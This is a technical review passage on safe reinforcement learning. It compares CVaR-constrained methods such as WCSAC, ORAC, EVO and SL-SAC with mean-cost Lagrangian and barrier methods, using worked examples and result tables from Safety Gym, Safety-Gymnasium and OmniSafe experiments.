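At α = 0.05, the estimate of CVaR from a batch of 100 episodes is the average cost of the five costliest. Suppose each episode has a cost of 100 with probability 0.05 and a cost of 10 otherwise, so the true mean is 14.5 and the true CVaR is 100. About one batch in four has three or fewer episodes with a cost of 100. With exactly three, the CVaR estimate is (3 × 100 + 2 × 10) / 5 = 64, which is 36 too low, while the estimate of the mean is only 1.8 too low. Batches with more than five high-cost episodes do not offset these underestimates, because the five costliest can't average more than 100.

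Smoothly varying costs are easier to estimate. If they are normally distributed, estimating CVaR at α = 0.05 as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many episodes. But the policy changes with every update, so an agent rarely has many episodes from the same policy. It can assume a shape for the distribution or reuse episodes from older policies, but both introduce errors.

### What a bell curve misses

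The first version of WCSAC assumes that episode costs follow a normal distribution. It therefore estimates CVaR as the mean plus k standard deviations, and every episode contributes to that estimate. If the costs follow a different distribution, the estimate can be wrong even when the mean and standard deviation are exactly right.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a maze where the short path to the goal leads past a guard post. Passing the post has a cost of 2 if it is empty and 20 if it is guarded. The table compares the Gaussian formula with the true CVaR at α = 0.05. The first two guard probabilities come from the paper's experiment, and the third is added for contrast.

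| Probability of a guard | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 14.9 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 9 | 29.6 | 20 |

With a limit of 16, an agent using a Gaussian critic would accept the path in the first row, even though the worst 5% of its episodes cost 20 each. In the last row, the formula gives a CVaR above the maximum possible episode cost.

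### How a quantile critic computes CVaR

In the journal version of the WCSAC paper, Yang and colleagues add a critic that assumes no particular shape for the distribution of future cost. This critic, an *implicit quantile network*, takes a state, an action and a fraction τ between 0 and 1. It outputs the τ-quantile of future cost, the level that future cost stays at or below with probability τ.

During training, the target for this output is the cost of the present step plus γ times a randomly chosen quantile for the next state. The training loss weights the error by τ when the output is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. For τ = 0.9, an output that is too low therefore counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the output up until about nine in ten targets lie below it.

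To estimate CVaR, the agent draws several values of τ at random between 1 − α and 1 and averages the critic's outputs. With a guard probability of 0.10 and α = 0.05, every true quantile in that range is 20, so a well-trained critic gives the correct CVaR.

The critic still has to learn the highest quantiles from few examples. Yang and colleagues also use a smoothed version of the loss (the Huber loss) to make training easier. They note that this can bias the estimated distribution and leave the size of the bias to later work.

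### The SpyGame experiments

Yang and colleagues compared the two critics in SpyGame, a toy problem in which each episode is a spy's career. On every mission, the spy chooses a risk level *a* between 0 and 1. The average cost of a mission equals *a*, and the average reward also rises with *a*.

In one version, every career lasts 100 missions and the cost limit is 25. The total cost is a sum of many independent costs, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. In the other version, the limit is 15, and spies retire early unless their average reward after five missions exceeds 0.15. The low total costs of these short careers add a second peak to the distribution. Yang and colleagues tested each final policy on 10,000 episodes.

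At α = 1, where only the mean matters, the critics performed almost equally well. At smaller α, the results depended on the distribution:

- With one peak, both critics kept CVaR within the limit at every α. Both became too cautious as α fell, the Gaussian critic more so.
- With two peaks, the Gaussian critic kept to the limit only for α between 0.7 and 1, and exceeded it by more as α fell. The quantile critic stayed within the limit at every α but grew increasingly over-cautious.

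Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile methods may estimate the spread of a distribution less accurately than its mean, which could explain the excess caution. They attribute the Gaussian critic's failure to the shape of the distribution, but the rules of the game make this doubtful. Even a spy who always chooses a = 0, and so has the lowest rewards, fails a single check after the fifth mission only 22.5 per cent of the time, so short careers form the smaller peak of the distribution. If 20 per cent of careers cost 1 and 80 per cent cost 15, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 22.0 at α = 0.1, well above the true value of 15. An accurate Gaussian fit would therefore have made the agent too cautious. The critic may instead have learned the wrong mean or variance, or WCSAC may have caused the violation by averaging CVaR estimates over states from the middle of episodes.

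Tests on Safety Gym also point to a problem other than shape. The cost limit was 25, and each cell lists reward, mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.5 over 1,000 test episodes.

| Critic and training level | Point robot, Goal level 1 | Car robot, Button level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
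| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

At α = 1, the Gaussian formula reduces to the mean, so the shape of the tail has no effect on the estimate. The agent with the Gaussian critic still broke the limit on both tasks. Its multiplier had quickly fallen to a small value, which suggests that the critic underestimated even the mean cost. The agent with the quantile critic stayed within the limit it was trained for in all four cases, but it learned hardly anything on the Button task. The comparison also included plain SAC, CPO and PPO with a multiplier, but no Lyapunov or barrier method.

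### Trust-region CVaR with old data

In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, Kim and Oh (2022) keep the Gaussian formula but estimate its inputs from more data. Their earlier method, TRC, extends CPO to a CVaR limit and learns only from episodes of the current policy. Off-policy TRC also learns from a replay buffer.

Each update predicts two averages for the new policy, the mean cost and the mean squared cost, from which the variance follows. Each prediction has two parts:

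1. Estimate the average for the current policy from fresh episodes.
2. Add the change expected from the new policy's actions, calculated from stored steps. Multiply each step's contribution by the new policy's probability of the stored action, divided by the old policy's probability.

If the new policy is twice as likely to take a stored action, that step counts double. This corrects for different choices within a state but not for how often the robot visits the state, so the prediction becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the stored data. Kim and Oh therefore shrink the permitted update as that distance grows. If D is the KL divergence between the policies behind the stored data and the current policy, an update may change the policy by at most x, where

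> x + √(D × x) = δ.

With δ = 0.001, the value they use, x is 0.001 when D = 0, 0.00038 when D = 0.001, and 0.00008 when D = 0.01.

Kim and Oh tested the method at α = 0.125 on two locomotion tasks, three Safety Gym tasks and a simulated Jackal, a wheeled robot that must drive around obstacles. They replaced Safety Gym's cost of 0 or 1 with one that rises smoothly near obstacles. They compared the method with CPO, TRC, WCSAC, CPPO and an off-policy version of TRPO that ignores cost, but did not run every baseline on every task. They cite Lyapunov and control-barrier methods but did not test them.

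Both versions of the method, with α = 0.125 and α = 1, had fewer total violations than the baselines on all tasks. The α = 0.125 version had fewer violations than the α = 1 version on three tasks and about as many on two others, where the robots were less stable. Since the α = 1 version also had fewer violations than the baselines, reusing data seems to explain part of the improvement, separately from the CVaR limit.

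The amount of data per update made a large difference on the Goal task with Point:

| Stored steps per update | Reward | Total violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17.1 | 85,211 |
| 5,000 | 14.6 | 45,238 |
| 10,000 | 14.6 | 27,951 |

Kim and Oh also ran the trained policies on a real Jackal without further learning. Off-policy TRC and TRC both completed ten episodes without a violation. Ten episodes are too few to say much about rare failures, since a robot with a one in ten chance of a violation in each episode would still complete all ten without one about 35 per cent of the time.

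### Optimistic exploration against excess caution

An agent that overestimates the cost of a safe route may never try it often enough to correct the estimate. In the maze from McCarthy and colleagues, the long path has a fixed cost of 4, and the CVaR limit is 5 at α = 0.05. The short path would satisfy a limit on mean cost but violates the CVaR limit, so the long path is the right choice. WCSAC with a quantile critic often took neither path and never reached the goal.

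Their algorithm, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), uses a separate policy to collect data. It trains several cost critics and two reward critics, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. It then shifts each action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic CVaR:

- The optimistic reward is the critics' average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- The optimistic CVaR comes from quantiles that the algorithm lowers in the same way, by a multiple of the critics' standard deviation.

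The weight on cost falls when the optimistic CVaR is below the limit and rises when it is above. A bound on the KL divergence keeps the exploring policy close to the learned one, and shrinks to zero during training. The learned policy trains as in WCSAC.

| Probability of a guard | WCSAC: runs that found the long path | ORAC: runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 80% |

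Each percentage is based on ten runs. SAC with a multiplier on mean cost always took the short path, as expected. McCarthy and colleagues had to help the agents by placing a small bonus in a maze corner on the long route.

The gains on Safety-Gymnasium were smaller. The cost limit was 10, episodes lasted 400 steps and each method had ten seeds. On the level 1 Goal task at α = 0.5, ORAC earned a return of 34.2 with a cost CVaR of 8.9, compared with 33.8 and 8.7 for WCSAC. On the Button task, ORAC met the limit with a CVaR of 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it with 11.9. At α = 0.25 on that task, both exceeded the limit, ORAC with 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

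McCarthy and colleagues also simulated a building with random power cuts, where the agent must store energy in advance to keep the temperature comfortable. Both risk-averse methods met a limit of 720 at α = 0.05, and ORAC lost about 8 per cent less reward than WCSAC. In all of these tests, they compared ORAC only with WCSAC and SAC with a multiplier, not with a Lyapunov or barrier method.

Quantile critics can also be too permissive. WCSAC trained for a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.5 reached 14.3 on the Goal task and 25.8 on the Button task with its original method of averaging quantiles. When McCarthy and colleagues replaced the average with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, CVaR fell to 9.0 and 13.0. They used this version of WCSAC in the Safety-Gymnasium comparison.

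### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a curve only to the costly end of the distribution. Their method, EVO, rests on a theorem from extreme value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a threshold approaches a *generalised Pareto distribution* as the threshold rises. The probability that the excess is larger than x is then

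> (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Two parameters are easier to estimate from a few extreme episodes than a whole curve.

EVO uses the mean cost as its threshold. Suppose the mean is 20, half the episodes are above it, σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2. One in ten of these costlier episodes exceeds the threshold by more than 14.6, so 5 per cent of all episodes cost more than 34.6. EVO requires 34.6 to be no more than the cost limit. It therefore constrains value at risk, not CVaR, which is 44.5 at α = 0.05 under the same curve.

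EVO enforces its requirement with an update like CPO's. If the added 14.6 stayed the same, a limit of 25 would require a mean of at most 10.4. The method is therefore similar to CPO with a safety margin that depends on the data. Gao and colleagues did not compare it with CPO under a stricter limit. That comparison would show whether the tail model helps beyond providing a margin.

Two details weaken the statistical case. The theorem applies to high thresholds, and the mean is usually not a high threshold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not much larger than ordinary ones. EVO also reuses old data to get more extreme examples, but it multiplies the cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. A cost of 40 becomes 20 if the action is now half as likely. This gives the correct average for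 the new policy but distorts the tail, because the robot never incurs that cost of 20.

Gao and colleagues also prove that EVO's estimate of a high quantile varies less than that of quantile regression. They compare the methods with equal numbers of samples, although EVO can use only episodes above the threshold. With a threshold that half the episodes exceed, the formulas give EVO a 53 per cent lower variance at the 95th percentile. The reduction is only about 5 per cent if both methods start from the same episodes. Adding old data can lower the variance further, but it introduces the distortion described above.

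The experiments covered four navigation and four velocity tasks, with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. They compared EVO with CPO, the Gaussian version of WCSAC, two Lagrangian methods, and Saute and Simmer, which add the remaining cost budget to the state. They did not include a Lyapunov or barrier method. EVO's average cost came under the limit quickly and stayed there, and its return was similar to CPO's. Gao and colleagues also scored each method by dividing its average return by its rate of violations plus a constant. EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks, though its lead was small on three of the velocity tasks. On two navigation tasks, 10 or 20 samples were enough to fit a useful tail.

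### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) keeps the quantile cost critic but does not use it to set the Lagrange multiplier. Its algorithm, SL-SAC, calculates CVaR from the actual costs of recent episodes and raises the multiplier if the result is above the limit. This prevents a critic that underestimates costs from lowering the multiplier, as one appears to have done in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Such a critic can still cause the policy to favor risky actions. The recent episodes are a small sample, so this CVaR estimate has the same problem as the batches of 100.

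"Langevin" refers to random noise that SL-SAC adds when it updates the reward critics. This helps the critics avoid poor solutions and stay different from one another. The noise made the cost critic unstable, so SL-SAC trains that critic without it.

The test covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with α = 0.5, a limit of 25 and five seeds. The baselines were WCSAC with a quantile critic, and SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG), each with an ordinary and a PID-controlled multiplier. An appendix adds CPO and PPO with a multiplier. Neither set includes a Lyapunov or barrier method.

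SL-SAC had the lowest cost on seven of the ten tasks, tying with WCSAC at zero on one of them. Its mean cost was within the limit on all ten. On the Ant velocity task, it had the highest return (3,104) and the lowest cost (3.6), compared with 2,846 and 10.6 for WCSAC. On the level 1 Goal tasks with Point and Car, WCSAC had lower costs than SL-SAC but only about half the return.

These figures are mean costs, so they do not show whether SL-SAC met its CVaR limit. The aim of a constrained problem is also to maximize return within the limit, rather than to minimize cost. Among methods whose mean cost was within the limit, SL-SAC had the highest return on four tasks. The circle task with Point was an exception, where TD3 with an ordinary multiplier earned 69.6 at a cost of 4.0, while SL-SAC earned 46.7 at a cost of 19.2.

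### Tail error compared with mean-cost error

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* also lets us compare errors in CVaR with errors in the mean. If a critic's quantiles have a root mean squared error of δ over the whole distribution, the error in the mean is at most δ and the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α.

| α | Largest possible error in CVaR |
|---|---|
| 1 | δ |
| 0.5 | 1.4δ |
| 0.1 | 3.2δ |
| 0.05 | 4.5δ |

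The bound is reached when all the error lies in the tail. Suppose a critic is correct for the lowest-cost 95 per cent of outcomes and underestimates the rest by 10. Then δ is 10 × √0.05, or about 2.2. The critic underestimates CVaR at α = 0.05 by 10, but underestimates the mean by only 0.5. Errors are likely to be largest in the tail, where the critic has the fewest examples to learn from.

Lyapunov methods and logarithmic barriers for a CMDP need to estimate only the mean cost, so each estimate has a smaller error than an estimate of CVaR. Both methods can still magnify that error, because errors in the Lyapunov rule add up over an episode and a logarithmic barrier is very sensitive to errors near the limit. Control barrier functions with a known model do not estimate future cost, so their errors come from the model of the robot's motion.

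The mean can be estimated more accurately than CVaR, but it gives less information about the worst episodes. Suppose δ = 1, α = 0.05 and the limit is 25. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is at most 25 + 4.5 = 29.5. If only the estimated mean is within the limit, the true mean is at most 26, but CVaR could be as high as 26 / 0.05 = 520, which happens if one episode in 20 costs 520 and the rest cost nothing.

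## Which does better when the methods are trained on the same tasks?

Few researchers have trained methods that limit the mean cost and methods that limit its CVaR on the same tasks, so there is little evidence of which works better in practice. Only one study discussed here compares a logarithmic barrier directly with a CVaR method.

### WCSAC against methods that limit the mean

Yang and colleagues first tested WCSAC in 2021 on StaticEnv, a Safety Gym task in which a point robot starts from a random position and must reach a fixed goal without entering a fixed hazard zone. They trained each method with three seeds and a cost limit of 15, then ran its final policies for 300 episodes.

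| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring cost | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC with a multiplier kept its mean cost within the limit, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 142. That tenth contributes 14.2 of the mean of 14.3, so the other episodes had almost no cost. Only WCSAC trained at α = 0.1 kept the average cost of its worst tenth under 15, and it had the lowest return in the table.

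WCSAC at α = 0.9 got twice the reward of SAC with a multiplier, at less than a third of the cost. The risk measure cannot explain all of this difference. CVaR is never below the mean, so any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the same limit on the mean, yet SAC with a multiplier failed to find such a policy. With only three seeds, a single bad training run could also account for all 30 episodes in the worst tenth.

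The same researchers used ten seeds and lowered the StaticEnv limit to 8 in their follow-up study, which added the quantile critic. The next table compares both versions of WCSAC with the methods that limit mean cost, on StaticEnv and on two harder tasks with a limit of 25. Each cell gives return, mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.5.

| Method | StaticEnv | Point robot, Goal level 1 | Car robot, Button level 1 |
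|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring cost | 0.87 / 18.5 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| CPO | −0.63 / 9.3 / 14.7 | 21.5 / 43.0 / 50.4 | 3.6 / 80.2 / 116.3 |
| PPO with a multiplier | −0.76 / 6.3 / 8.9 | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.5 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.75 / 8.0 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 0.66 / 6.2 / 7.3 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
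| WCSAC, quantile, α = 0.5 | 0.40 / 5.1 / 7.2 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

On StaticEnv, the Gaussian version of WCSAC nearly halved the cost of the worst half of episodes compared with SAC with a multiplier, and its return was only 0.09 lower. The quantile version was the only one to meet the CVaR limit on the harder tasks, but its return on the Goal task was about half that of PPO with a multiplier, which met the mean limit.

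PPO with a multiplier came fairly close to the CVaR limit on the Goal task, although it wasn't trained to meet it. Its average cost over the worst half of outcomes was 23 per cent higher than its overall mean. If that ratio held, training it with a mean limit of 20 would bring CVaR down to about 25 without a distributional critic. The researchers did not try this, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a CVaR limit from the benefit of a stricter mean limit.

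The length of training also favoured WCSAC. Every method had 4.5 million steps on the two harder tasks, but CPO and PPO, which learn only from fresh episodes, converged more slowly than the methods with a replay buffer, such as WCSAC.

### A barrier against WCSAC in Circle2D

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compared SAC-LB, which adds a smoothed logarithmic barrier to SAC, with WCSAC at α = 0.5. They also tested CPO and Lagrangian versions of SAC and TRPO. Zhang and Bödecker also helped design CSAC-LB, a related algorithm.

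Their first test was Circle2D, a task they designed for quick experiments. A point starts to the right of a large disc and earns more reward the closer it gets to the disc's centre. Each step inside the disc has a cost of 1. A corridor in the left side leads towards the centre at no cost, so the best safe route goes round the disc and enters from the left. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

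On level 0 the disc is solid, so the point cannot enter it, and touching it has a cost. On level 1 the point can drive through the disc. Levels 2 and 3 add further notches in the edge, where an agent can settle in a mediocre position. The table gives return and mean cost, averaged over three seeds with 100 test episodes. Returns are negative because reward depends on the distance to the centre.

| Level | CPO | SAC with a multiplier | SAC-LB | WCSAC |
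|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21.7 / 19.6 | −14.5 / 0 | −15.8 / 0 | −19.0 / 1.7 |
| 1 | −25.3 / 7.0 | −13.7 / 3.3 | −15.6 / 0.5 | −18.1 / 0.3 |
| 2 | −22.3 / 4.9 | −7.5 / 6.3 | −14.2 / 0 | −11.6 / 3.5 |
| 3 | −19.2 / 8.3 | −14.1 / 6.3 | −14.0 / 0 | −15.4 / 0.01 |

SAC-LB stayed within the limit on every level and beat WCSAC on levels 0, 1 and 3. On level 1 it was the only method that settled in the corridor without breaking the limit. WCSAC usually stopped at a safe but poor position. TRPO with a multiplier exceeded the limit on every level, and from level 1 on it drove through the disc.

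Averages over seeds are misleading here. On level 2, WCSAC appears to have a higher return than SAC-LB while staying within the limit, but Eckel and colleagues explain that some of its runs ignored the disc while others stayed in a notch and incurred no cost. One run with a cost of 10.5 and two with none would average 3.5. A user deploys only one of those policies, and the one with a cost of 10.5 breaks the limit by a wide margin. The result for SAC with a multiplier on level 1 could hide a similar split.

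Circle2D provides some evidence that a barrier can help an agent find a better safe route. It provides little evidence about risk, because on most levels the better agents ended with almost no cost. On levels 2 and 3, none of the methods trained an agent to reach the corridor safely.

### Three Safety-Gymnasium tasks

The result did not hold on larger tasks. Eckel and colleagues trained the same methods for 10 million steps on the level 1 Circle and Goal tasks with Point and on the velocity task with Hopper, all with a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives return, mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.5.

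| Method | Point, Circle level 1 | Point, Goal level 1 | Hopper, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier | 19.8 / 74.7 / 140.1 | −1.6 / 27.1 / 49.0 | 868 / 15.1 / 15.2 |
| CPO | 35.5 / 13.2 / 24.5 | −0.4 / 42.6 / 85.2 | 531 / 18.7 / 19.2 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 57.5 / 182.4 / 202.3 | 25.7 / 57.1 / 83.0 | 1,218 / 264.9 / 311.5 |
| SAC-LB | 44.5 / 119.5 / 137.8 | 26.4 / 64.6 / 96.9 | 1,175 / 369.3 / 447.6 |
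| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.3 / 92.7 / 139.6 | −5.1 / 42.0 / 73.1 | 458 / 74.6 / 75.7 |

SAC-LB and WCSAC ended over the limit on all three tasks. CPO met the limit on the Circle and Hopper tasks, and also kept CVaR at or below 25 on both, even though it limits only the mean. TRPO with a multiplier also met the limit on Hopper, with a higher return than CPO. No method met the limit on the Goal task.

On that task, SAC-LB's return of 26.4 was far higher than WCSAC's −5.1, but SAC-LB behaved as if it had no cost limit. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of an open-source library, lists a return of 27.2 and a cost of 45.9 for TRPO trained on the same task without regard to cost. WCSAC incurred a cost of 42 and made no useful progress toward the goals.

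One possible cause is the scale of the limit. With γ = 0.99, an agent with a total cost of 64.6 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of only about 6.5. If the limit of 25 was not converted to the same scale, the barrier would treat the policy as safe. Yang and colleagues convert the limit for WCSAC, but Eckel and colleagues, who list a discount factor of 0.99, describe no conversion. This is a guess, and it does not explain WCSAC's result. A critic that underestimates cost would produce the same pattern.

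These figures come from three seeds and just ten evaluation episodes after training, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of the worst five episodes. The researchers tried only one risk level, which they chose because it had worked best overall in the original WCSAC tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the methods handle the rarer failures that α = 0.1 is for.

### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

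Eckel and colleagues mainly wanted to propose a new measure of safety during training. Two episodes can have the same total cost even if the robot briefly crosses the edge of a hazard several times in one and stays deep inside it in the other. They consider the long stay more harmful, and also less informative because crossing the edge teaches the agent where the boundary is.

Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), takes four steps:

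1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values among the episodes the agent collects between two updates.
3. Group the results by the first, middle and last third of training.
4. In each third, average the worst tenth of the results.

Suppose two 50-step episodes have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. Dividing by episode length gives scores of 0.16 and 0.06. The last step of the calculation applies CVaR at α = 0.1 to unsafe runs during training, rather than to the cost of the final policy.

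On level 3 of Circle2D, this measure ranks the methods quite differently from the two usual ones:

| Method | Final mean cost | Cost rate in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier | 9.0 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| CPO | 8.3 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 6.3 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| SAC-LB | 0 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

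The final cost depends only on the policy at the end, so it can be zero even if training was dangerous. The cost rate covers all of training but counts every unsafe step equally, whether it is isolated or part of a long stretch. CPO, SAC-LB and WCSAC all have a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training the longest unsafe stretches lasted about half an episode for SAC-LB and WCSAC, compared with a fifth for CPO. The SAC-based methods kept entering the disc for long stretches during training, although their final policies avoided it.

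A low EMCC does not mean that a policy is safe. TRPO with a multiplier has the lowest EMCC in the last third of training because it learned to cross the disc by the shortest path. Each crossing takes about 9 of the 50 steps, or 0.18, which is close to its EMCC of 0.19. Every crossing also broke the cost limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

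Dividing the cost by the length of the episode can also distort the ranking. Early in training on Hopper, TRPO with a multiplier scored 0.85 and SAC-LB scored 0.76, but TRPO's episodes were much shorter. An episode with 17 unsafe steps out of 20 scores 0.85, while one with 760 consecutive unsafe steps out of 1,000 scores 0.76. The researchers regard TRPO's higher score as correct, because a dangerous policy can have few unsafe steps in total if its episodes are short. But the second episode would be far worse for a robot that wears out or overheats at high speed.

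The second step of the calculation puts CPO and TRPO at a disadvantage because they collected 10 or 20 episodes between updates, while the SAC-based methods collected one. Suppose one episode in 100 scores 0.5 and the rest score zero. With single-episode batches, EMCC is 0.05. With batches of ten, nearly a tenth of the batches contain a bad episode, and EMCC rises to 0.48 for the same behaviour. This makes CPO's low scores late in training more impressive, and comparisons that favour SAC-LB over CPO less convincing.

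### IPO and C-TRPO in the CSPO tests

A larger comparison from 2026 includes two barrier methods but no CVaR method. Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO, their Lagrangian method that temporarily increases the penalty, against 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. The barrier methods were IPO, which uses an ordinary logarithmic barrier, and C-TRPO, which Milosevic and colleagues introduced in 2025. C-TRPO adds a barrier-based term to the bound on how far the policy may move in one update, so the policy can't move as far when it moves towards the cost limit.

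The table gives return and cost with a limit of 25.

| Task | CSPO | PPO with a multiplier | IPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 1,826 / 23.8 | 2,749 / 15.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 186 / 27.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
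| Swimmer | 91.4 / 4.8 | 64.3 / 30.5 | 45.3 / 25.6 | 68.2 / 16.5 |
| CarButton | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 1.1 / 34.7 | 0.7 / 34.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 19.3 / 24.8 |

IPO finished over the limit on eight of the nine tasks, usually by 1 to 5 points. Belouadah and colleagues say one of its weaknesses is that it needs a safe first policy. They also used a single penalty setting for IPO on all nine tasks, although one argument for IPO is that it is easy to tune. C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five velocity tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks.

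A barrier did not reliably keep the mean cost within the limit on these tasks. IPO exceeded the limit on twice as many tasks as PPO with a plain multiplier did. CSPO always met the limit but did not always earn the most reward. On HalfCheetah, C-TRPO earned over a third more reward than CSPO at almost the same cost.

The figures are interquartile means over the last 100 epochs, which discard the highest and lowest quarter of the values. This makes return comparisons less sensitive to outliers, but it removes some of the evidence needed to judge safety. If the cost were 20 in four epochs out of five and 60 in the fifth, the ordinary mean would be 28 and the interquartile mean 20. A method could look safe in the table while breaking the limit in a fifth of the epochs, so the table cannot be used to judge CVaR.

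Separate figures show how quickly CSPO and five of the other methods got back under the cost limit, but they don't include either barrier method. On the Goal task with Point, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to recover, compared with 7.1 for PPO with a multiplier. On Ant, each of these two methods had about 122 violations, but CSPO recovered in 5 epochs on average and PPO with a multiplier in 14.

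### What the OmniSafe tables add

OmniSafe trains its on-policy methods for 10 million steps on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. OmniSafe's *Penalty Function Algorithms* describes an implementation of IPO, but the on-policy benchmark has no results for it or for any Lyapunov or CVaR method. The benchmark reports the standard deviation of cost, which gives a rough idea of the tail of the cost distribution.

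The spread in cost is often large. On the level 1 Goal task with Car, PPO with a multiplier had a mean cost of 21.7 and a standard deviation of 32.1. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests a few very high values. FOCOPS, which also limits the mean, had a mean of 31.7 and a standard deviation of 93.5 on the same task. OmniSafe does not report CVaR, so readers can't tell from its results how high costs were in the worst tenth of episodes.

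A simple method did surprisingly well in the same tables. It uses TRPO to train on a version of the task where each episode ends once its cost reaches the limit. Each cell gives the return, then the mean cost with its standard deviation.

| Task, level 1 | TRPO with a multiplier | CPO | TRPO with early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 18.5 / 23.0 ± 8.5 | 20.5 / 28.8 ± 7.8 | 16.3 / 22.1 ± 6.1 |
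| CarGoal | 27.0 / 26.8 ± 5.6 | 25.5 / 43.3 ± 14.4 | 22.1 / 18.0 ± 1.4 |
| PointButton | 6.9 / 31.2 ± 20.6 | 4.0 / 40.0 ± 4.5 | 9.5 / 25.0 ± 0 |
| CarButton | −0.4 / 37.5 ± 31.7 | 0.8 / 37.9 ± 27.4 | 4.3 / 25.0 ± 0 |

On both Button tasks, ending episodes early gave a higher return and a lower cost than CPO or TRPO with a multiplier. If no episode's cost can exceed 25, the mean cost and the CVaR at every α are also within the limit, so the agent doesn't need a distributional critic. The simulator can simply end the episode, but a real robot would need a safe way to stop wherever it was, such as the backup policies used with control barrier functions, and stopping in the middle of a hazard zone might not end the danger.

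Rankings can also change with the choice of tasks within the OmniSafe library. On the four tasks in OmniSafe's *Case Study*, the penalty method P3O is more cautious than PPO with a multiplier: it earns less reward, and its cost crosses the limit less often. In the full benchmark, P3O has a higher mean cost than PPO with a multiplier on 11 of the 14 tasks. A comparison on only three or four tasks, such as the one between SAC-LB and WCSAC, could easily rank the methods incorrectly.

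### No joint test of Lyapunov and CVaR methods

None of the comparisons discussed here trains a Lyapunov method and a CVaR method on the same task under the same limit. The twelve-task test by Sikchi and colleagues includes Lyapunov and barrier methods but no CVaR method, and tests of newer CVaR methods include neither Lyapunov nor barrier methods.

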